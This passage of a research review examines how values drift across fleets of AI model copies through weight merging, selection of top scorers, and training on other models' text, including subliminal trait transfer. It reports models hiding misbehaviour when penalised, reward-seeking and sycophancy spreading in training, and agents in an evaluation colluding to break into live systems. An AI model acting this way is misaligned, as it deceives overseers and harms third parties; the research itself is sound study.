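Horoi and colleagues found less damage with wider adapters, and Kozodoi and colleagues suggest this partly explains why their own result differed. Gilestro's setting was the mildest. Each parent kept half of its update instead of an eighth, and a program generated the puzzles, so the data probably contained few oddities to memorize. A fleet would look more like the other two settings, with many copies and untidy data from real work. Frequent merges of lightly trained copies therefore seem safer for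 plain averaging.

All of these specialists learned from example answers. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) notes that most explanations of merging are based on models trained this way, and argues that reinforcement learning reduces conflicts between tasks. Copies that learn on the job from rewards might therefore merge better than these results suggest.

### From conflicting skills to conflicting values

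Kim and Lee (2026) come closest to merging values directly. In *MAPES*, they trained separate adapters for honesty, helpfulness, truthfulness and following instructions, then merged all four. The honesty test measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more honest of two answers, and the instruction test measures how often it obeys explicit requirements.

| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Honesty | Instructions followed |
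|---|---|---|
| Before training on values | 49.2% | 39.7% |
| Uniform average of the four adapters | 67.2% | 34.9% |
| Their own merging rule alone | 52.5% | 20.0% |
| Their rule, then further training | 72.1% | 39.9% |

The plain average kept most of the gain in honesty. The more elaborate rule lost nearly all of it, though further training then repaired the merged model. The honesty test has only 61 questions, so the gap between 67.2% and 72.1% is three questions. The four values were also broadly compatible. Kim and Lee compared the directions in which training for each value would push the base model and found an average similarity of 0.51, where 1 means identical. An honest answer is often also helpful, so this experiment resembles merging different skills more than merging opposite answers.

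Copies in different workplaces could learn opposite answers to a moral question, such as whom to tell about a mistake in a colleague's report. A copy in a hospital might learn to tell the supervisor at once, while a copy in a design studio might learn to tell only the colleague. If both learned their rule for the same kind of request, they resemble the specialists that sorted lists in opposite directions. The merged model might follow neither rule reliably and might also be worse at judging when a mistake matters.

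The analogy could fail in two ways. First, real requests carry clues about their setting, so a model could learn without contradiction that hospitals and studios need different conduct. Gilestro created conflict by removing such clues. Second, many values are matters of degree and have a workable midpoint. Merging a blunt copy with a tactful one might produce a fairly blunt model, whereas a half-reversed list is useless. No experiment described here tested either possibility.

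A direct test would start with four kinds of pairs, all copied from one safety-trained model and given equal amounts of training:

| What the two copies learn | What the pair would test |
|---|---|
| Opposite rules for the same moral questions | Whether conflict damages the merge |
| The same rule for the same questions | Whether shared training data does |
| Rules for different moral questions | Whether growing apart does |
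| Opposite rules, with the setting stated each time | Whether context removes the conflict |

The researchers would count how often the merged model followed each parent's rule and how often it followed neither. They would also need to reword each question, because a model that reports mistakes in one phrasing and hides them in another has no stable rule, even if its average looks like a compromise. They would use several prompt formats to avoid the blind spot that Zhu and colleagues found, and include tasks with real choices to test whether the model's behavior matches its answers. They would also measure honesty and refusals to see whether a conflict over one rule damages values the parents share.

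The same copies should then go back to work and merge again for many generations. If some kept practising one rule while others learned a new rule each generation, with equal training, the experiment could also separate the effect of an adapter's age from the effect of how many rules it has learned.

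## What does keeping the best-scoring copies do to values that are not scored?

A developer with many trained copies will usually keep only the ones that score best. Breeders have long selected animals this way, and have often changed more than they intended. From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses this example to warn that training a language model for one skill can make unrelated behaviour more common. With many copies this can happen twice, because the developer trains each copy for skill and then chooses among them.

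### Population-based training

Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced population-based training in 2017. They designed it to find good training settings, such as the size of each training step, during a single run. The method repeats four steps:

1. Train several copies in parallel, each with its own settings.
2. Score all of them on the same test.
3. Replace the weak copies with duplicates of the strong ones.
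4. Change the duplicates' settings a little and continue training.

In the third step, a weak copy loses everything it has learned and receives all of a strong copy's weights. The weak copy therefore takes on the strong copy's values in full, whether or not the test measures them.

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to language models. On Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, the best of eight copies reached 79.4% on the test within 66 hours, and the best of sixteen reached 81.0%. The full runs had 82 replacements with eight copies and 180 with sixteen, or about ten or eleven per place in the population.

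With this many replacements, the ancestry narrows quickly. If each replacement copied a random member over another, all *N* members would trace back to a single copy an average of (*N* − 1)² replacements earlier, which is 49 replacements for eight members and 225 for sixteen. Copying the best scorers makes this happen faster. The final eight models therefore probably all descended from one copy partway through the run and inherited any unscored habit it had then, though later training could have changed that habit.

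### Evolutionary merging

Evolutionary merging selects among sets of merging coefficients, much like the automated search in Hammoud and colleagues' merges. *EvoGM* (2026) starts with the plain average, the individual experts and some random mixtures, scores each on validation questions, and uses a learned generator to propose better coefficients. Periodically, the best merged models become the new experts and the program recalculates the task vectors. If all of these models have lost a value, every later merge is built from models that lack it.

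Other methods differ in how they search. *Darwin Family* (2026) first estimates which parts of a model matter for reasoning and concentrates on those. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) keeps a changing archive of diverse models, because merging works best when the parents differ. The archive might happen to preserve a value that the current best scorer lacks, but only if the models that hold it are skilled enough to be kept.

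Scoring takes the most computation, since every candidate has to answer a large set of questions. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a method that needs less, MERGE³, which estimates a candidate's score by assuming that its ability is a linear combination of its parents' abilities. When the researchers merged a mathematics model with three models for particular languages, accuracy in each language was 10 to 20% higher than with standard merging. But that assumption could fail badly for a value, as it would have for Gemma's toxicity score when Hu and colleagues mixed in a little of the base model.

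The expense also gives developers a reason to leave value tests out of the score, even though Hammoud and colleagues' merges were much safer when the search included those tests.

### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published a formula for how selection changes the average of any trait in any population:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here *z* is the amount of the trait in each parent, and *z̄* is the population's average. Copying success, *w*, is the number of copies a parent leaves divided by the average number, so *w* averages 1. Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a parent and its copies at the end of the generation.

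The covariance measures the effect of selection. It is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more copies, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if the trait and copying success are unrelated. The other term measures the effect of transmission, which for a fleet means any change in the trait while the copies learn. This term weights each parent by the number of copies it leaves, so a change in a line the developer drops has no effect.

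The covariance also equals *r*σ<sub>w</sub>σ<sub>z</sub>, where *r* is the correlation between copying success and the trait, and σ<sub>w</sub> and σ<sub>z</sub> are their standard deviations. If every copy has the same amount of the trait, σ<sub>z</sub> is zero and selection cannot change the trait's average. A full merge makes all the copies identical, so later selection can act only on differences that have appeared since the merge.

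Suppose a developer has ten copies. Five report 90% of their mistakes and five report 70%, for an average of 80%. The developer keeps the five most skilled copies and duplicates each. During the next round of learning, every copy's reporting rate falls by one percentage point.

| How honesty relates to the skill score | Copies kept (90% honest / 70% honest) | Selection | Transmission | New average |
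|---|---|---|---|---|
| It lowers the score | 1 / 4 | −6 | −1 | 73% |
| It raises the score | 4 / 1 | +6 | −1 | 85% |
| No link, averaged over many trials | 2.5 / 2.5 | 0 | −1 | 79% |

In the first row, the kept copies average (90 + 4 × 70)/5, or 74%, six points below the original average. The correlation between honesty and copying success is −0.6.

The last row is an average, and individual draws vary around it. When honesty and skill are unrelated, the best five copies include an average of 2.5 from each group, but 21% of the time four or more come from the same group, which moves average honesty by at least six points up or down. A developer who saw honesty fall by six points in one generation could not tell whether honesty had lowered the score or the draw had been unlucky. Telling the two apart would take many generations, as with the shared bias and random noise in the earlier toy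 model.

### Traits that spread with a high score

Biologists say that a gene hitchhikes when it becomes common because it sits close to a useful one. Similarly, a value that is not scored can spread because the model that holds it scores well for other reasons. Suppose one of ten copies hides its mistakes, and this has no effect on skill. One of the ten then finds a much better way to do its job. If the developer doubles the number of its descendants each generation, they can fill all ten places after four generations. There is a 10% chance that the successful copy was the one that hides its mistakes, in which case the whole fleet now hides them.

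A larger fleet doesn't reduce this risk. If 100 copies in 1,000 hide their mistakes, the chance that the winner is one of them is still 10%. Random drift also leads to either every copy or no copy having a trait, but it takes much longer in a large population. One outstanding copy can take over a fleet of 1,000 in ten doublings.

Selection also happens within a single model during reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earned a high reward more likely. Soubki and colleagues treat a model's possible answers as the population and show that the Price equation gives the change in any trait of those answers. For behaviour that a tester can judge from the answer alone, the equation's transmission term is zero, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

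They tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model that they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer that somebody else had suggested, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. After 100 training updates, they measured sycophancy (undue agreement with the user) by testing whether the model followed wrong suggestions.

| How often the training suggestions were right | Runs that ended up following nearly every wrong suggestion |
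|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

When a question has four options, following a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing. If the suggestion is right more often than that, following it earns a reward more often than guessing, so sycophancy can spread even though nobody rewards it directly. Runs under identical conditions still ended differently, and the outcome may have depended on whether the model first became good at arithmetic or at following suggestions.

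In every condition, the sum of the Price covariances matched the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.016 on average. In another experiment, the same method tracked features of a 2-billion-weight model's internal activity, and its estimates correlated at 0.98 with the changes Soubki and colleagues observed. The Price equation is true by definition, so the close match only confirms that researchers can estimate its terms from samples. The method needs the model from before and after each update, so it explains a change without predicting the next one.

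Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward for each answer that shows an unwanted trait. This makes the value part of the score, but training may then teach a model only to satisfy the test. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers penalized misbehaviour visible in models' reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

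A developer choosing among whole copies could instead use the value test as a filter, dropping any copy that fails and ranking the rest on skill. This selects less strongly for high test scores than rewarding every extra point does, but it leaves fewer copies to choose from. Suppose five of ten copies pass, and skill is normally distributed and unrelated to the value. The most skilled of those five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the most skilled of all ten.

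### Forecasting how far a value will move

*Value Dynamics*, a five-week project from a BlueDot course, goes further and tries to predict the final level of a value. It started with two open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, and trained one of two dispositions into them. One was a preference for risky gambles, measured by how often the model chose them. The other was a habit of writing insecure code, scored from 0 to 1 based on the model's answers to three fixed questions about its own coding.

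In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it rated highest. The model trained on those answers and was then tested for the disposition again on new prompts. The runs used different judges and sources of answers.

Two measurements drive the forecast. Spread is the standard deviation of the disposition among the six answers. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the disposition, so it is positive if the judge tends to prefer risky answers, even for some unrelated reason. The kept answers should then differ from the six by roughly

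$$\text{spread} \times \text{agreement}$$

Suppose three of six answers choose the gamble, so the average and the spread are both 0.5. With an agreement of 0.4, the kept answers should average about 0.7. If all six answers were the same, the spread would be zero and no judge could change the average.

This is a simplified form of the selection term of the Price equation. The general version, which animal breeders use, has another factor for how strict the selection is. When a judge keeps the best two of six answers, the kept answers average 0.95 standard deviations above the mean in the judge's ranking, assuming a normal distribution, so the extra factor is close to 1 and the simple product works. A developer who kept one copy in 100 would need a factor of about 2.5.

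Measurements from the first round alone predicted a run's final value with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. The forecast's error rose only from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. This is a good result for such a simple rule, but assuming no change is an easy forecast to beat when a judge's choices shift values strongly. Most of the change came in the first rounds. Across all rounds, predicting the next measurement from the average of the kept answers gave an error of 0.081, versus 0.128 for assuming no change.

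Two experiments, each run once, changed the factors on purpose. In one, the answers had become so alike that the value had stopped changing, and adding answers from the base model restored enough spread for the judge's choices to move it again. In the other, the value had climbed nearly to the top of the scale, and a judge that always preferred the less risky answer reversed the climb. Developers may therefore be able to correct a drifting value by changing the judge, but establishing this will take more than one run of each kind.

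The largest source of error was that agreement changed during a run, because training kept changing the answers the judge received. In one set of runs that differed only by chance, this was enough to make some rise and others fall.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, reports a more extreme case, in which Qwen3.5-2B rated its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and trained on those ratings. Zhong ran this 60 times with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, using two wordings of the rating request. No two runs ended quite alike. Some models claimed human-like feelings, one was loyal to the Party and one wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. When a model judges itself, a chance shift in its values also changes how it rates answers, which can push its values further in the same direction. Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy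 project, and a model this small is easy to destabilize.

The two dispositions in *Value Dynamics* are narrow, and a judge can see either in one short answer. Honesty about a mistake halfway through a long job is much harder to measure. The forecast would also be imprecise if applied to a small number of whole copies, because a correlation estimated from ten copies has a standard error of about 0.3. A developer would need to combine measurements from many generations, or compare many more copies, to know whether copies with higher skill scores tend to hold a value less strongly.

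### Varied training and reward-seeking

Some habits can raise the score on many kinds of task. One is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what the grader will reward and acts on that. A reward-seeking model may behave well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour, so the habit can spread without lowering any test result.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers can use it to test arguments they have so far mostly made in words. The team checked the framework against several training pipelines and models. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

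A toy model in the forum essay *Physics of RL* gives one explanation for such an effect. Each attempt at a task either uses reward-seeking reasoning or does not. At the core of the model is something close to the replicator equation from evolutionary theory. If *p* is the share of attempts that use the reasoning, and *s*<sub>R</sub> and *s*<sub>L</sub> are the average scores with and without it, then

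$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(s_R - s_L)$$

The right-hand side is the covariance in the Price equation for a trait that an attempt either has or lacks. The habit spreads as long as it brings higher scores, and it spreads fastest when half of the attempts use it. In the essay, both kinds of attempt also improve with practice, and practice on one task partly carries over to others.

Variety matters because reward-seeking carries over from one kind of task to another. Suppose a tenth of what a model learns about reward-seeking on one kind of task transfers to every other kind, while tricks for a single task do not transfer. If the developer spreads the same amount of training evenly over 100 kinds of task instead of one, each trick gets 1% of the practice it had before. For any given task, reward-seeking gets that 1% plus a tenth of the other 99%, or 10.9%.

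The conclusion depends on reward-seeking giving some advantage on average and transferring at least as well as ordinary skill. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task does not improve the reward-seeking attempts. One reader objected that reward-seeking might depend on skills specific to each task, in which case a model would gain more by improving those skills.

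Experiments so far disagree. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that, within one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, later versions sided more than earlier ones with what they believed their grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026), a participant in a training course, repeated the test on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and found no such effect. The models and their training differ in too many ways to tell why the results differ.

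A fleet whose copies work in hundreds of jobs and pool what they learn would have very varied training. If scores depend on pleasing graders, the same arithmetic should help reward-seeking spread through the fleet. The arithmetic also applies to any other general habit that raises scores. Checking one's work, for example, is useful in almost every job, so it should spread too unless the score penalises the time it takes.

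### Unselected content in Hintze's lineages

A value can also decay without any selection against it. Hintze followed three lineages of tiny language models in which each parent wrote out a text from memory. The text was both a program that trained the child and the material the child memorized, so a writing error became a mutation. At every step, one child replaced the parent, even if the child was worse.

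One lineage carried the table of moves for the block-catching game, and Hintze selected only on the score in that game. Each step produced 20 children, and the lineage continued from the best player that could still reproduce. The score rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 steps, while the rest of the text deteriorated. At the second step, a mutation in the training code doubled the computation for most later copies. At step 97, the part of the program that varied the table became unable to write three of the twelve letters in use. The lineage kept both faults because the children that carried them had good tables.

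Another lineage carried 100 facts as questions and answers, such as the capital of France. Hintze selected it for copying itself efficiently and reliably, and recorded its answers without using them for selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had changed and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly. Correct answers fell by about 0.06% per step, and at that rate 56 would remain after 1,000 steps.

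The third lineage carried an abridged short story. The story lost its title, some words lost letters, and two deletions cut it from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. Selection may have caused part of this damage, because copies that took less computing power to make counted as fitter, and a shorter story reduced the computing power needed for every later copy. Selection could also weaken a careful habit that uses computing power. If a developer scores speed as well as correct answers, copies that double-check their work will tend to lose to copies that don't.

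These rates do not transfer to large models, because Hintze's lineages had one parent at a time, changed through errors in copying text, and had no reference copy to correct them. But the lineages show that steady improvement on the selected task can hide the decay of everything else, even the mechanism that makes the improvement possible.

### One test for every copy

Selecting for a task also makes a population more uniform, which is dangerous if the test later changes. Brennan and colleagues, a group of economists, model a lineage of identical agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct when the two conflict. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%. All the copies face the same condition at the same time, and only those that chose the rewarded action reproduce.

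If a share *p* of the copies choose the task and each rewarded copy leaves two others, the lineage's long-run growth factor per generation is

$$2\,p^{0.8}(1-p)^{0.2}$$

| Share choosing the task | Chance that a given copy succeeds | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | × 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.21 |
| 90% | 74% | × 1.16 |
| 99% | 79% | × 0.79 |
| 100% | 80% | Dies out when conduct first counts |

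An individual copy does best by always choosing the task, but if every copy in a lineage does so, they all fail together, and the lineage has only an 11% chance of surviving ten generations. A lineage grows fastest when the share of its copies making each choice matches how often conditions favor that choice, much as an investor spreads money over assets that do not all fall at once.

A developer who scores only task completion in effect creates an environment where putting the task first always scores best. Selection then favours the disposition in the last row of the table, and its weakness stays hidden until the copies meet a situation where conduct matters. Merging could make this worse because it gives every copy the same weights, so they would all respond in much the same way. Identical copies can still respond differently if each chooses partly at random, but not if their disposition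 is fixed.

The case for variety applies to conduct that people judge differently in different situations. It does not imply that a fleet needs some dishonest copies as insurance. When the environment never rewards breaking a rule, the best share of copies that break it is zero, and uniformity has no downside.

A real failure can involve many agents without involving all of them. Brennan and colleagues describe an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents worked on cybersecurity tasks in separate environments. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators also recorded agents refusing and showing restraint.

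The model's arithmetic assumes that success is all or nothing, whereas most developers would correct a copy that behaved badly or restore an earlier version. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the best division can change when outcomes are less extreme. The assumption is closest to the truth when one serious violation leads a company or regulator to withdraw the whole fleet. In that situation, the researchers see a case for a fixed prohibition that experience cannot weaken, although the copies could not unlearn a mistaken prohibition either.

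They also ask how long a learner's good conduct would last in a new setting that rewarded only the task. Their learner counts how often the environment has rewarded each action and chooses actions in proportion to those counts. Suppose it starts with a count of one for each action and then sees good conduct rewarded 900 times. After 100 rewards for the task alone, it chooses the task about 10% of the time (101 in 1,002), and it would take 900 such rewards to make the two actions equally likely. If it remembers only its latest 200 experiences, 100 rewards are enough. A developer can therefore make good conduct last longer by keeping old examples of it in the training data, but violations become common well before the learner comes to favor the task.

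## Do copies pass on values through the text they train on?

A merge passes on a share of every change in a copy's weights, including changes whose effects nobody has noticed. Copies can also learn by training on text that other copies wrote. A developer can read this text and delete examples of bad conduct before anyone trains on it, which seems to make this method easier to control than merging. But experiments have found that training on a model's output can pass on traits that no reader would find in the text, and that it loses much of what the model could do.

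### Model collapse

When each model in a lineage trains only on output from the one before, rare content disappears first and the output drifts towards whatever is most common. Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in 2024. They found that the damage was minor when each generation kept 10% of the original data.

The main cause is random drift in the examples that reach the next model. Gilestro tested this in a small image generator trained on thirty kinds of handwritten digits (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), some of them rare. Each new network then trained only on digits drawn by the previous one, for 15 generations. By the end, the network drew a single blurred shape, and the number of kinds, as measured by a separate classifier, had fallen from thirty to one. When about 10% of each generation's training images were real digits, all thirty kinds survived in four repeats.

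Counting the kinds of output a network produces can miss a loss, because the network may still produce every kind but in the wrong proportions. For example, a model that once admitted 90% of its mistakes and now admits 20% still admits some and fails to admit others. To detect collapse in a value, a developer has to measure how often the model shows that value.

### A child taught from its parent's samples

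Hintze measured how much of a real language model survives one such step. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million weights and had trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The child had the same design but started from random weights. It trained on text that the parent wrote without a prompt, and learned to match the parent's probabilities for every next token. Hintze had also fine-tuned the parent to write a short program on cue, and the child trained directly on that program at regular intervals.

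After 2 billion tokens, or about two days on a data-centre chip, the child beat chance by a third as much as the parent did on seven benchmarks. For example, if guessing scored 25% and the parent 55%, the child would score 35%. It was far better at copying the program. From about 1 billion tokens on, most of its attempts produced a working program, and many were exact copies.

The child kept more of the facts the parent was most confident in, and its predictions were closest to the parent's on text like the parent's own unprompted writing. More training would help, but Hintze's data can't show whether the child would eventually catch up.

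Whether a trained value would survive like the program or fade like the knowledge depends on how the developer passes it on. In unprompted text, a model rarely refuses a request or admits a mistake late in a long job, so a child model that learned only from such text would probably lose these habits along with the obscure facts. Training every generation directly on examples of honesty would probably help honesty survive, like the program.

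But a model can recite a text without being able to use it. When Hintze trained a tiny model only to copy the text with the 100 facts, it reproduced every line but could not answer any of the questions until he also trained it to answer them. A child model could likewise recite a rule about admitting mistakes without following it, so the examples need to show that behavior in many tasks.

Copies in a fleet have an advantage over Hintze's child because they start with trained weights and so already hold the original values. The text they train on matters only if it changes those values.

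### Traits hidden in unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from text that has nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Give a model a system prompt (standing instructions that users don't normally see) telling it that it loves cats. This model is the teacher.
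2. Ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the instructions about cats.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter in the original experiments removed 23 to 38% of the number data, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with computer code and written reasoning instead of numbers.

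Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and several animals. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, it mentioned wolves in 20.8% with an adapter of width 8, the width Cloud and colleagues had used, and in 50.4% with width 32. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any width.

### The argument from gradients

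Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain the effect. Suppose that the teacher has moved a short way from the starting weights θ₀, by a task vector τ. Let *J* be the table of numbers that shows how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about *J*τ. A student that also starts at θ₀, and takes a small step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, changes its weights by

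$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \tau$$

The product of this change with the teacher's own is

$$\tau \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\tau \rVert^2$$

which is never negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, or in the worst case at right angles to it, whatever the text is about. If the teacher's change came from a small training step, the student's step cannot increase the error that the teacher's training was reducing.

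In a simple example, a model has two weights, and the first sets its preference for owls. The numbers it outputs depend on the first weight plus twice the second. Training a teacher copy raises its first weight by 0.3, which raises its numbers by 0.3. When a student copy of the original model trains to match those numbers with a step size of 0.1, its weights rise by 0.03 and 0.06, so its preference for owls increases slightly. In an unrelated model, the numbers might depend on twice the second weight minus the first. Matching the same increase would lower that model's first weight by 0.03 and weaken its preference for owls.

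*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a very simple version of the effect. A teacher and a student start as copies of one small network, which has outputs for recognizing digits and extra "ghost" outputs with no task. The student trains only to match the teacher's ghost outputs on random noise, yet it learns to recognize digits it has never seen.

The proof covers one small training step, but real students take many steps and usually train on sampled words instead of the teacher's full outputs. It also doesn't guarantee any transfer. If the outputs on the chosen prompts barely depend on the weights that hold the trait, *J*τ is close to zero and the student learns almost nothing about the trait.

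### How much the shared start matters

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning works between different models, but much more weakly than between copies of one model. Early experiments had suggested that it works only between copies. The study used Pythia models with 160 million weights and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

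| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

The pattern was similar but weaker in larger OLMo models, where the median gain was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.1 to 3.4 points for the others. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required so much training that the students became worse at predicting ordinary text.

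The copies in a fleet belong in the first row, at least until they have moved far apart. Using an unrelated model as the teacher would help if the student trained on sampled text, but it might not if the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for copies of the same model.

### Explanations and limits

A simple internal change may account for most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the teacher's instructions mostly shift its internal activity in one direction, and that training gives the student a similar shift. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students picked up almost nothing. They also added each animal's direction to an untrained copy. For four of the sixteen animals, this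 produced no preference, and students did not pick up a preference for any of those four from the teacher.

If the same holds for values, broad dispositions should pass on more easily than detailed rules. General misalignment may be one such disposition, since Nadaf's adapters had nearly the same direction whatever kind of bad advice they had learned.

The signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo. Shuffling the numbers had nearly eliminated the effect in larger models, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) takes this as evidence that the signal is a fragile, model-specific pattern. Developers therefore could not rely on shuffling or rewording the training text to remove a trait.

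Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of adapters because it weakened when the adapter was very narrow or very wide and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the weights of a small model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites another result in which it appears at every adapter width once the learning rate and amount of data are adjusted. The training method affects how strong the effect is, but avoiding adapters would not be a reliable defence.

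The system prompt also affects how often a student shows a preference it picked up in training. When Nief and colleagues trained a student under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's usual one. A developer who tested only with the usual prompt would have missed the preference.

Skills seem harder to pass on this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model learned to predict sets of four whole numbers, and its predictions explained 92% of the variation in those numbers. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text explained 38%. Another student, trained on words sampled from the teacher, learned to answer with four numbers, but its predictions explained none of the variation.

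### Misalignment through harmless answers

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied a trait much closer to a value than a preference for wolves is. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to give bad medical or sports answers and used them as teachers. A language model filtered out any harmful answers from the teachers, and students, which were copies of the original model, trained on the rest. A judge then measured how often each student gave coherent but unsafe, false or unhelpful answers. The original model did so 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

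| What the student learned from | General questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's written answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's probabilities for every word of those answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| The teacher's scores for the student's own answers | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Askin and colleagues did not filter the students' own answers in the last row, but filtering them in a separate comparison left the students just as misaligned. The general questions may still overstate the hidden part of the effect, since a filter can miss subtly bad advice. This is much less likely with the mathematics problems. The teacher matters as well as the text, because students that learned the teacher's probabilities for correct worked solutions it had not written still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time.

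Alignment also transferred, and more completely than misalignment did. When misaligned students learned from an aligned teacher, their misalignment fell nearly to the original model's level, even though the training text was not about safety. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training made this easier. A developer could use this effect by having a reference copy teach the fleet's latest model between merges, which should work best while the two models' weights are still similar.

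### Transfer over many generations

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that, unlike model collapse, a subliminal trait need not make a model worse at anything, and that its persistence over several generations had yet to be studied. Vo and colleagues have since tracked a preference for owls through ten generations. Each student was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained only on numbers from the previous model. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the first teachers to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first generation, each one kept on average about 90% of the previous rate, and the losses shrank over time.

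These figures come from three lineages. Vo and colleagues chose two of them because nearly all of their teachers' output passed the number filter. A lineage whose first teacher wrote mostly words lost the preference, so the results show that a trait can last this long but not how often it does.

When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation student never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the teacher's direction on all 20 test questions. Adding that shift to the original model, also without a system prompt, made it mention owls in 18.9% of answers. A model's weights can therefore carry a trait that a test of its answers doesn't detect.

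Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether seven traits, including sycophancy and contempt for humanity, grow stronger when the training text openly shows them. When each generation started again from the original model, the traits mostly held steady or faded. A trait grew substantially in only 12 of the 270 runs that trained on generated documents, and those models usually became less coherent.

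Growth was reliable in one setting, where each generation kept the previous weights and learned to prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's. A fleet that keeps learning also carries its weights forward, so regularly restarting from the original model would remove one of the conditions for runaway growth. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) also found in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* that refusals can erode when a model repeatedly trains on its own predictions, although this did not happen with randomly chosen harmless prompts.

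### Pooled text and merged weights

All of these students had one teacher at a time, but a fleet would probably pool text from many copies. Vo and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether a subliminal trait survives such mixing. The gradient argument gives a rough prediction. If *N* copies with task vectors τ₁ to τ<sub>N</sub> answer similar prompts, and the student learns from all of them equally, its first step is

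$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \tau_i \right)$$

The sum in brackets is the change that plain averaging would make to the weights. Training on pooled text should therefore dilute a trait that only one copy in 100 has, much as a merge does, and preserve one that all the copies share. But a merge passes on the whole average change, while training on text passes on only the part that affects the outputs on those prompts.

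The dilution disappears if the developer picks the most skilled copy and trains all the others on its text. Every student then learns from the same teacher and shares its starting model, and transfer is strongest under these conditions. Filtering the text for bad conduct would not prevent the transfer, so the developer would need to test the teacher's values before training the other copies.

### Texts that change while the weights stay fixed

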